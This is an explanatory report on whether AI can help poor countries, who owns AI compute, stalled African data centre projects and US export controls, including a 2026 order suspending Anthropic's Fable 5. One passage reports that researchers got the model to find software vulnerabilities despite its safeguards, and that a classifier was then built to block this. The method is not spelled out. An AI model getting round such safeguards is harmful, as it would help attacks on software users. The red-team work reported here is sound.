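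Countries don't need their own frontier models or data centres for this. A few companies have already spent billions developing the models, and others can adapt them to local languages and conditions for much less. The Bank recommends what it calls "small AI", low-cost tools that can reach people through text messages, voice calls and basic phones where electricity and internet access are poor. In 2025, for example, India's government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers by text message. Farmers could receive the forecasts without a smartphone or mobile data, and didn't need to know that AI was involved.

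Small AI could therefore avoid several obstacles that keep people offline. Someone who can't read can listen to a voice message, and one forecasting centre can serve every farmer with a phone.

### The case against

Under Development's *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle* takes the opposite view, arguing that phones were an exception, that poor countries lack most of what AI needs, and that fixing one shortage does little good while the others remain. An entry-level device that can go online costs the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa about 99 percent of a month's income. Under Development also points out that electricity has been useful for 140 years and still hasn't reached much of Africa, in response to some optimists' claim that a technology as useful as AI will attract investment in whatever it lacks.

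AI can also fail outside the places where developers trained it. A model for detecting tuberculosis flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays in a South African screening study. The developers of a dermatology app reported about 70 percent accuracy on their own patients, who were mostly light-skinned. When researchers tested the app on dark skin in Uganda, its top five suggestions included the correct diagnosis 17 percent of the time. The app never suggested the correct diagnosis for fungal infections, the most common condition in that sample.

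Even a correct answer may not help people who lack the means to act on it. Earlier detection of breast cancer achieves little where patients can't get chemotherapy or radiotherapy. A midwife can use AI-assisted ultrasound to identify a dangerous pregnancy, but the mother still needs a surgeon, blood and a hospital she can reach in time. Reviews of farming advice programmes have found that farmers often learned new methods but did not reliably earn more, because they lacked credit or buyers.

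The World Bank accepts much of this. Its paper *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* names weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as constraints on AI. The Bank would also see the failed diagnoses as a reason to adapt AI to local conditions rather than avoid it. The dispute is over how often a cheap, well-adapted tool can work despite these constraints. Adapting a tool also requires local data, which are often on paper. In a 2024 survey of doctors in Bangladesh, only 5 percent kept digital patient records.

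On this point, the trials support the sceptics more than the Bank's optimism would suggest. The programmes in Benin City and at Penda show that AI can produce gains in poorer countries once somebody has supplied computers, training and supervision. The Kenyan business trial, in which owners used the AI on their own phones and decided for themselves what to do with its advice, came closest to leapfrogging but found no average gain. The Bank says that the gains already seen in public services come largely from predictive algorithms, such as those used in weather forecasts. These suit leapfrogging better than chatbots do, because users only have to receive an answer and don't need to understand how the system works.

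### Few exposed jobs

Another argument is that AI will affect poor countries less because they have few programmers, analysts and other office workers, whose tasks it does best. Under Development notes that about 57 percent of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture and a third in services, compared with 3 percent and 74 percent in high-income countries. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 26 percent in low-income countries, counting both the jobs it would help and those it would threaten. Poor countries would then face less disruption but also a smaller rise in productivity.

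If AI lowers costs by a fraction $c$ in activities that make up a share $s$ of national output, total output rises by about $s \times c$. If AI cuts those costs by 10 percent, an economy in which it affects 40 percent of output gains about 4 percent, while one in which it affects 10 percent gains about 1 percent.

However, shares of jobs understate $s$ in poor countries. Farming employs more than half of workers in low-income countries but produces only about a quarter of their output, so services make up a much larger share of output than of employment. The exposure figures also include only what AI can do for workers, not what it can do for their customers. A farmer's job is barely exposed to AI, yet a good monsoon forecast can change what she plants. At Penda, the AI assisted a small number of clinicians who saw tens of thousands of patients.

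*Under Development* replies that a more productive radiologist may improve people's lives without making the country richer. This distinction is fair and explains some of the disagreement. The World Bank counts better diagnoses and school results as development even if national income hardly changes for years.

### Who gets the gains

The sceptics' last argument is about who benefits within countries. Under Development expects people with money and education to benefit first, as they did from high-yield seeds during the Green Revolution, when crop yields in many poor countries rose sharply. The trials offer some support for this, since the stronger businesses in Kenya and the stronger students in Nigeria gained most. But the girls in Benin City gained more than the boys, so AI doesn't always favour people who are already ahead.

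The blog Under Development argues that countries gain far more from owning a frontier model than from using one. If AI eventually does a job without human help, the job will no longer require workers in Lagos or Manila, and the income will go to whoever owns the system. The blog contrasts this with M-Pesa, whose gains it says stayed with the people who needed them. That overlooks M-Pesa's foreign shareholders, though most of its value did go to users.

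How the gains from AI will divide between users and owners depends largely on price, and neither the user counts nor the trials show what that division will be. A clinic that pays a few dollars a month for a tool that prevents a serious mistake gains far more than it pays, even if all the money goes to a company in California. If a single company controlled the only good model, it could charge much more and keep most of the benefit. The World Bank treats concentration as partly an advantage, because countries can build on models that others have paid for, but it also warns against depending on any one supplier.

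The two sides also make different comparisons. Under Development argues that poor countries will gain less from AI than rich ones, but it doesn't argue that AI will make them poorer in absolute terms. The Bank compares a poor country that uses AI well with the same country without it. AI could therefore help a Kenyan clinic make fewer mistakes while Kenya fell further behind the countries where the AI's owners live.

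## Who owns AI computing power, and two attempts to host it in Africa

Many governments want AI data centres in their own countries, to depend less on foreign companies and keep more of the income. A data centre in Nairobi with its own copy of a model could keep answering a clinic's questions if an undersea cable failed. But in most countries, foreign companies run the data centres and supply their chips.

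### Territory, operators and chips

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu measure control of compute at three levels: the territory where a data centre stands, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the company that sells its chips. The host government can tax the data centre, inspect it or cut off its electricity. The owner's home government can give the company orders, and the chip seller's home government can stop new supplies.

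The researchers studied nine cloud providers, companies that rent out computers over the internet. Together, the nine have about 70 percent of the world market. They are Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. A provider groups its data centres into clusters called cloud regions. The researchers used the providers' customer websites to record which regions offered AI chips, and whether those chips were suitable for training models or only for inference.

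They found 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* puts those 132 in 33 countries, 24 with hardware for training and nine with hardware for inference only. Other reports, including The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, give 32 countries. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in its cloud regions, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

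| | AI cloud regions on its territory | AI cloud regions its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union | 27 | 6 |
| Rest of the world | 57 | 0 |

The zero results from the method, because all nine providers come from the United States, China or Europe. (The six European-run regions include any run by Exoscale, which is Swiss.) American companies run at least 61 AI cloud regions outside the United States. The European Union has slightly more regions on its territory than the United States does, but its companies run very few of them.

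South Africa has only one of the three levels, territory. It hosts four AI cloud regions, two for training and two for inference, which is as many as South Korea or Australia, according to iAfrica. Foreign companies own all four, and most of the chips in the study came from the American company Nvidia. Taiwan's factories make the vast majority of these chips, yet the island hosts fewer AI cloud regions than South Africa. The three levels don't capture Taiwan's power because Hawkins and her colleagues recorded who sells a chip, not who manufactures it.

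The study leaves out smaller local providers and the private data centres that some AI developers build for themselves. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) has broader coverage. It uses public reports to list 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries, excluding the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment value. Companies from the host country operated 11 percent by value, and another 36 percent had no identifiable operator. American companies therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the value of projects with a known operator, though this could be too high if they publicise their projects more than small local firms do. The data end in 2024.

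The operator's nationality matters because a government can claim legal authority over its own companies abroad as well as over its own territory. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. If a Kenyan hospital kept its records on a Microsoft server in Kenya, Microsoft could face demands from both the Kenyan and American governments. Richardson and colleagues caution that control depends not only on a legal claim but also on whether the company cooperates and whether the government can enforce its orders.

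### Where the chips go and who owns them

Counting data centres gives a small one the same weight as an enormous one. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI counts chips instead. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show where they go next, though the records miss any later smuggling.

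In October 2026, Epoch estimated that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries shared the remaining 18 percent. The Taiwanese news service Sun Media (2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China had 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them were less powerful.

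Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity the world adds is doubling every nine months. If a country bought the same amount every year, its share of new capacity would therefore halve every nine months.

Ownership of AI computing power is about as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers.

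Epoch's published summaries contain little about poor countries, but the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, has data on co-location data centres, which rent space to many customers. Only some of these centres have AI chips. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77 percent of co-location capacity and lower-middle-income countries, including India and Kenya, had 5 percent. Low-income countries, with about 9 percent of the world's people, had less than 0.1 percent. They weren't making up for this by renting computing power abroad either, since their share of American cloud exports in 2023 rounded to zero.

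### A geothermal data centre at Olkaria

In May 2024, during a visit to Washington by Kenya's president, William Ruto, Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42 announced plans to invest 1 billion dollars in Kenya. G42 would lead the construction of a data centre running on geothermal power from the existing stations at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, and Microsoft would use it to open a cloud region for East Africa. The companies also promised to develop an AI model in Swahili and English, train people in digital skills and improve internet connections. At that stage they had signed a letter of intent rather than a final contract.

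Sandy Okoth of the investment agency Invest Kenya said the data centre would start at 100 megawatts and later grow to one gigawatt (allAfrica, *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres*, 2026). All data centres operating in East Africa had a combined load of 30 megawatts, according to a 2025 industry report.

Okoth said that Kenya produces around 3,000 megawatts and that its consumption peaks at about 2,400. The 600 megawatts left over would have covered the initial data centre but not the full one.

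| | Initial phase | Full size |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 100 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Share of Kenya's supply | 3% | 33% |
| Share of peak consumption | 4% | 42% |

Okoth also said that the project would have used more than half the country's power, which these figures don't support. He may have meant electricity used over a whole year. A data centre runs day and night, while most other demand falls after the evening peak. One gigawatt running constantly would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, more than half of the about 14 that Kenya has recently generated annually.

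At full load, even the initial 100-megawatt phase would use 73 million kilowatt-hours a month. That is about as much as nearly seven million households would use at the rate of the newly connected rural families in Busia and Siaya.

The full-size Olkaria data centre would have needed many times the money that the companies had announced. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at close to 40 billion dollars. At that rate, the announced 1 billion dollars would pay for 25 megawatts. That sum might have covered only the first buildings, or ordinary cloud servers, which cost much less than AI chips.

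By May 2026 the talks had stalled. Awonusi (2026), in *The grid inside the grid*, attributes this to requests for guaranteed capacity payments. A capacity payment is a fixed sum that a customer owes for available capacity, whether or not the customer uses it. Kenya's national utility already pays some private power stations this way. Okoth similarly said that G42 had wanted government guarantees for the full expansion, which would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers in a private sector investment".

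I think Kenya was right to refuse, at least on the terms Okoth described. G42 had a reason to ask, because nobody knew how much computing power East African customers would buy, and a half-empty data centre loses money quickly. But the government was no better at predicting demand than Microsoft, which sells cloud services. The companies would have kept the profits from strong demand, but Kenyan taxpayers would have had to pay for idle machines if demand was weak.

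The government instead offered changes that would apply to every large electricity user. It promoted cheaper off-peak tariffs and rules that let companies buy electricity directly from private producers over the state's transmission lines.

The project may not have been abandoned. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described it in August as suspended, and the headline of Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) called it Microsoft's most stalled project in Africa. The company's new regional head has experience dealing with governments, which suggests that it still wanted a deal. In October, however, Microsoft was reportedly closing the engineering operations of its Nairobi development centre (Whitehead, *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations*, 2026).

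The Greek group Amaco Energy has proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would take no power from the grid, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*. The project is still only a plan, as Olkaria was in 2024.

Electricity also holds up projects in rich countries. In October 2026, Microsoft left a British AI data centre project because of delays in getting power (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimate that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States over 500 million dollars over its lifetime. They calculate that a company should be willing to pay at least double the American price of electricity to open a year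 sooner. Cheap power alone therefore can't attract data centres to a country if investors expect to wait years for it.

### What an hour of computing costs

Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, asks why developing countries with cheap electricity don't earn much by selling computing power abroad. Lokshin, a World Bank economist, built a trade model covering 85 countries. Buyers in each country choose the cheapest supplier after allowing for two penalties, so the price they compare is, in simplified form,

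$$P_{jk} = c_j\,(1+t_{jk})\,(1+s_{jk})$$

Here $c_j$ is the cost of producing an hour of computing in country $j$, and $t_{jk}$ is the penalty for network delay between the supplier and a buyer in country $k$. Lokshin calls $s_{jk}$ a sovereignty premium, the extra cost because buyers in $k$ don't trust country $j$ with their work. The model also caps each country's supply and corrects for energy subsidies, which make power look cheaper than it is.

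Hardware makes up about 90 percent of the production cost, and chips cost roughly the same everywhere. Production costs therefore differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries, and even a modest penalty can cancel out the benefit of cheap power. Several developing countries were among the cheapest producers, but when Lokshin added the sovereignty premium, they lost nearly all of their potential exports to rich countries.

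Financing costs can matter even more than electricity costs. Lokshin compares large cloud companies in rich countries with operators in developing countries that raise money locally. If the local operator's cost of capital is 10 percentage points higher, each hour on one AI chip costs about 29 cents more. That is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers, which works out to about 7 cents.

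To see where these numbers come from, suppose a chip and its share of the server cost 26,000 dollars, last four years and run all the time. They use 1.2 kilowatts, including cooling. Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour in the buyer's country and 4 cents in a developing country. The owner borrows at 8 or 18 percent and, for simplicity, owes the full price throughout.

| Cost of one chip for one hour | Buyer's own country, 8% interest | Developing country, 8% interest | Developing country, 18% interest |
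|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $0.74 | $0.74 | $0.74 |
| Interest | $0.24 | $0.24 | $0.53 |
| Electricity | $0.12 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Total | $1.10 | $1.03 | $1.32 |

If finance is equally cheap in both countries, the developing country can supply computing for 7 cents less than the buyer's own country, a saving of about 6.5 percent. A sovereignty premium of 7 percent would cancel that saving. At 18 percent interest, the developing country's computing costs 20 percent more than the buyer's own, and it would still cost more even if its electricity were free.

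The example assumes that the chip is always busy, but the owner has to pay for the hardware and the interest even when nobody is using it. If customers in the developing country used the chip half the time, each hour they used would cost about 2 dollars, even at 8 percent interest. Empty machines can therefore cost an operator far more than cheap power saves, which explains why G42 cared so much about guaranteed payments. (The table leaves out the building, the network and the staff, so actual rental prices are much higher.)

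Investment so far fits the model. Kyrgyzstan, which Lokshin ranks as the cheapest potential producer, has only 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil have attracted the most foreign investment among developing countries, although their costs are only average. This doesn't prove that trust and finance are the reason, since those three countries also have far more customers at home. The sovereignty premium is also hard to measure, because there are no published figures for the price at which a foreign customer, such as a German bank, would agree to run its software in Kyrgyzstan.

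A country can avoid high interest rates by letting a foreign company with cheap capital build and own the data centre, as Kenya would have done at Olkaria. The data centre is then on the country's territory, but its operator is foreign. A locally owned company would keep more control in the country but would probably pay more to borrow.

Lokshin's model is also about exports. A Kenyan hospital that wants to keep its records in Kenya may trust a local data centre more than a foreign one, so the sovereignty premium would favour Kenya. Local operators would still face expensive finance and idle machines, but they wouldn't have to persuade foreigners to trust them.

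### Cassava's AI factory in South Africa

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is trying something closer to local ownership. In March 2026 it announced the launch of an "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre full of its AI chips, in South Africa. Cassava said the data centre would give African businesses local access to powerful computing, keep their data on the continent, and let developers build models for African languages.

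TechRepublic's *Global Divide* describes a $500 million plan for five such data centres. Cassava said in 2025 that it would begin with about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and later add 12,000 in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Cassava estimates that the five would meet only a fraction of Africa's needs.

There is little public information on the project's progress. Accounts of the launch describe what was promised, but not how many chips are running, what Cassava charges or how many customers it has. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much difference the project has made.

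It does have potential customers. In Kenya, the start-ups Qhala and Amini have rented computers overseas and worked at night, when prices are lower. Renting in Africa can cost more. Signwl, a company that tracks cloud prices, says that in May 2026 renting an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost 13.55 dollars an hour in Africa, compared with a global average of 7.32. A start-up that needed 800 hours of chip time to fine-tune a model would pay about 10,800 dollars in Africa and 5,900 at the global average price.

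Signwl's chief executive blames limited supply and high energy costs, but energy can't explain much of the price gap. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that uses 1.2 kilowatts costs 24 cents an hour to run, while the gap is over 6 dollars. A lack of competition is a more likely explanation. If so, Cassava could lower prices just by giving customers another choice. However, the figures come from a single company, and few places in Africa rent out H100s, so one or two expensive providers could be raising the average.

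Data centres in South Africa need reliable power, and the country has had years of blackouts, although supply has recently improved. Awonusi gives the example of another operator, Teraco, which is building a 120-megawatt solar plant in the Free State for its data centres in Johannesburg and Cape Town. The electricity will travel over the national network, an arrangement called wheeling. Such plants add to the country's generation, but they still rely on public power lines that South Africa needs to expand.

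In May 2026, community organisations challenged plans by the American company Equinix for two data centres in Cape Town that could together need up to 160 megawatts. They argued that the applications included too little information about electricity, water, emissions and backup power.

Cassava gives Africans more control than the foreign cloud regions in South Africa do. An African-led company decides who gets access and at what price, and it can give priority to universities or local start-ups. Because Hawkins and her colleagues covered only nine large providers, their study would not show this.

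Much remains outside African control, however. Nvidia designs the chips and writes the software that most AI developers use with them. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, and the American government decides which countries may buy them. Google also supports the project. Cassava's headquarters are in London, so a British court could have authority over it too.

African operators have another supplier in Huawei, which is trying to put Chinese chips into existing African data centres, according to The Decoder. Lacina Koné, who leads Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, said Africa was open to deals with anyone who could deliver. A second supplier improves a buyer's bargaining position, but Huawei has few chips to offer. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

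### The case for hosting

Lehdonvirta has compared countries with AI compute to oil producers, which have had outsized influence on world affairs because they control something others need. On this view, a country without compute will have to accept whatever terms the owners set.

A smaller amount of compute could still make a country less vulnerable. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries outside the United States and China should pool enough to make their dependence reversible. They would still use foreign services most of the time, but the pooled compute would give them a fallback if a supplier cut them off, and without it they couldn't credibly threaten to leave a supplier that ignored their rules.

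Local hosting does more than protect against cable failures. The World Bank points out that shorter distances help with tasks that need an immediate response, such as live speech recognition, though clinic staff typing a question will hardly notice the delay. Hospitals and ministries may be unwilling or legally unable to send sensitive records abroad.

Owning chips can also be cheaper than renting them when they are in steady use. The World Bank lists high long-term costs among the drawbacks of cloud services, and a national health service that used the same machines every day might spend less by buying them.

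A big data centre could improve the electricity supply. Kenya often has geothermal power to spare at night, and a customer that runs around the clock would buy some of it. A company that needs a lot of electricity might also finance power stations or lines that others could use. Awonusi wants governments to require this in their contracts and to publish what they promise in return, including any guarantees and tax breaks. He warns that without such conditions, a data centre can become an enclave with reliable power in a country short of electricity.

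### The case against

Compute is easy to trade across borders, so a country can use it without hosting it. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers while renting most of their compute. No low-income country can match the scale of their contracts, but a ministry or a start-up needs far less compute, and renting lets it avoid buying hardware that will soon be out of date.

Large data centres also don't suit small grids. Rwanda's power stations have a total capacity of about 406 megawatts, so one 100-megawatt data centre could take a quarter of it. Stanislav Kazanov, a data engineer quoted by allAfrica, recommends small modular data centres next to geothermal or solar plants, which could be built without waiting ten years for a better grid. They would be too small to train a frontier model but could run existing ones.

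Hosting may also give governments less control than they expect. If an American company operates the data centre, that company must still follow American law. When the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the order covered foreigners everywhere, so a Kenyan clinic would have lost access even if the models had run on chips in Nairobi.

Companies now sell products that they say will solve this problem. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined those from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI. It found that these products can give a country more control over its data, its computing infrastructure and the models it runs locally, but often rearrange its dependence on foreign companies. A government that buys a "sovereign" data centre from Nvidia will probably need Nvidia to replace the chips when they wear out.

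Full independence is out of reach for almost everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and could cost one to three billion by late 2027. The paper also accepts that a determined state can always build last year's model, which is enough for many public services but leaves the state dependent on others for the newest abilities.

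The case for hosting is strongest for small amounts of compute with a definite use, such as running a health ministry's models or supporting researchers' work. Several countries could share the cost, and the World Bank lists regional data centres and subsidies for researchers and small firms as options. The case is much weaker for a project like the full-size Olkaria data centre, which would have needed a third of Kenya's power supply and a public guarantee. Kenya would have taken on much of the risk, while Microsoft and G42 controlled the computing.

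## United States controls on AI chips and models

Kenya could have taxed and inspected a data centre at Olkaria, but US officials could have decided which chips went into it and, as they showed in June 2026, which models foreigners could use. The US government has this power because most of the companies that design AI chips, rent them out and train the best models are American.

### How American law reaches abroad

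The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. The controls still apply after a product leaves the United States, so BIS can require a licence when a foreign owner resells it. They also cover many products that foreign factories make with American technology, even if those products never enter the country.

Suppose a dealer in Dubai sells Nvidia chips made in Taiwan to a university in Nairobi. No part of the sale takes place in the United States, but BIS can still require a licence because Nvidia designed the chips in California and the Taiwanese factory uses American equipment and software. A dealer who sells without one risks prosecution and the loss of future supplies. A non-American company that designed its own advanced chip could face the same controls, since it would probably need the same factories.

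Export controls are harder to apply to cloud services. A customer who rents time on a computer never receives it, so BIS has not generally treated renting as an export. But when an American cloud company needs a licence to ship chips to a data centre abroad, BIS can attach conditions, such as limits on whom the company may serve.

For AI models, the government apparently relied on the concept of a deemed export. If a company reveals controlled technology to a French engineer in its California office, the law can treat this as an export to France.

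### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, it required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. The United States already restricted sales to China, and worldwide controls would have made it harder for Chinese companies to get around those restrictions by buying or renting chips in other countries.

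Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three groups of countries.

| Countries | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, France, Japan, South Korea | No national cap |
| About 120 others | Brazil, India, Kenya, Poland | A cap for each country |
| Adversaries and others under US arms embargoes | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | Almost none |

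BIS set the caps in units of processing performance. A chip's score is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and each capped country could import 790 million units between 2025 and 2027:

$$1979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800 \qquad\qquad \frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 50{,}000$$

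The cap therefore allowed about 50,000 H100s per country. Nvidia's newer B200 scores more than twice as high, so a country could have imported only about 22,000 of those.

Buyers and governments could get around the cap in several ways. A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these didn't count towards the national total. A government could double its country's cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. Companies could import far more if BIS approved their data centres, which required them to guard the buildings and networks, vet staff and suppliers, and report on their chips. American cloud companies with this approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one capped country.

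The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a developer gets from training a model, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download.

No low-income country was among the 18 allies. Most low-income countries were in the capped group, but about a third, including Afghanistan, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were under arms embargoes and could get almost no advanced chips. The United States had imposed those embargoes because of wars and repressive governments, not AI.

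For the capped low-income countries, money and electricity were much tighter limits than the rule. Even Cassava's first 3,000 chips in South Africa, a much richer country, would have used at most a small part of the national cap. A project as large as Olkaria, however, could have gone well over Kenya's cap for three years, because its initial 100 megawatts could have powered about 83,000 H100s at 1.2 kilowatts per chip. Microsoft might still have been able to build it with BIS approval, but a Kenyan company would have found it much harder.

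### What replaced the rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS said it acted because the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the capped group, even though goods normally move freely within the EU.

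Older controls stayed in place after the repeal. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to China and more than 40 other countries. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were not on that list, so buyers there no longer faced a cap. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was on the list because it was under an arms embargo, so it gained nothing from the repeal.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possible replacements for the rule: a stricter worldwide licence system without tiers, controls aimed at places where smuggling was common, and direct deals with individual governments. The administration soon began making deals, and in May 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement with the United Arab Emirates that would reportedly let the country import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Under the Diffusion Rule, the Emirates would have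 had the same national cap as Kenya.

A country with money, energy and diplomatic influence can benefit from such deals. A poor country has less to offer, so it may be better off under a general rule, even a restrictive one, that gives it an allowance without negotiation.

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies can propose packages that include chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government can help foreign customers pay for the packages it selects. The companies still need any export licences the law requires. The financing could help low-income countries, where high borrowing costs can cancel out the benefit of cheap electricity. But a ministry that buys everything from American suppliers has more to lose if Washington restricts any part of the package.

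The United States has also loosened its chip controls on China. In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to Chinese buyers case by case, instead of refusing them by default. Five months later, however, the government barred citizens of its closest allies from using two American models.

### Who lost access in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to a few partners working on cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

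The order applied to both allies and adversaries. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) names Canada, France, Germany, the UK, Japan and Italy among the countries affected. Americans could legally keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Two weeks later, OpenAI gave only a small group of partners access to its new GPT-5.6 models. It did so at the government's request rather than under an export order. The group appeared to include only American companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

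| 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A few partners | Not yet released |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody | Selected US organisations | A small group of partners |
| From 1 July | Users worldwide | Selected US organisations | Government cleared a broad launch on 8 July |

The US government's first approval for Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity model covered more than 100 American institutions, according to a report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners, so foreign organisations that wanted to use the model to defend their networks had to wait longer than American ones.

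The immediate harm to foreign users of Fable was probably modest. Anthropic's older models kept working, and Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals or ministries could have come to depend on it. A similar order against a model in use for a year could do much more damage.

### Whether other governments had a say

No public evidence shows that any foreign government took part in deciding to impose or lift the controls. Britain came closest, since its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. But Anthropic describes no British role in what followed, and the order barred the institute's British staff from using the model.

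A few days later, French President Emmanuel Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi both warned of an American cut-off at a G7 summit, according to Mitchell (2026), in *World Leaders Want American AI — But Fear the Off Switch*. They or others may have pressed for a change in private, but the published account of how the controls ended mentions only the US government, Anthropic and partners such as Amazon.

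Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the result of those talks. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

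The US government had used its oversight power to change how Fable behaved for everyone, so a programmer in Nairobi got back a slightly different product from the one that had disappeared. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers normally use that word to mean getting a model to do what people intend, without reference to any one country.

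### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

At the same time, the government was building a more regular way to review models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, tells national security agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers can then ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to be covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

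The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order has produced licensing anyway, because when OpenAI received the government's request, it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion. OpenAI complied with the request but said it did not want this process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026).

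The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covers, who has access to the framework, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent.)

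Conner's last question, whether developers can show foreign governments their unreleased models, matters most to other countries. If developers can't, even Britain's experts will have to wait until a model is on sale to examine it, or trust American tests whose details are classified.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a basis in an act of Congress. But a court has much less to review if a company agrees to a request. The Anthropic order formally used export law, though an essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the fit strained. A deemed export requires someone to release technology to a foreigner, while an order to block access covers answers the model has not yet generated. The Diffusion Rule would have created a clearer category for advanced models, but the same administration had repealed it.

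### The security case

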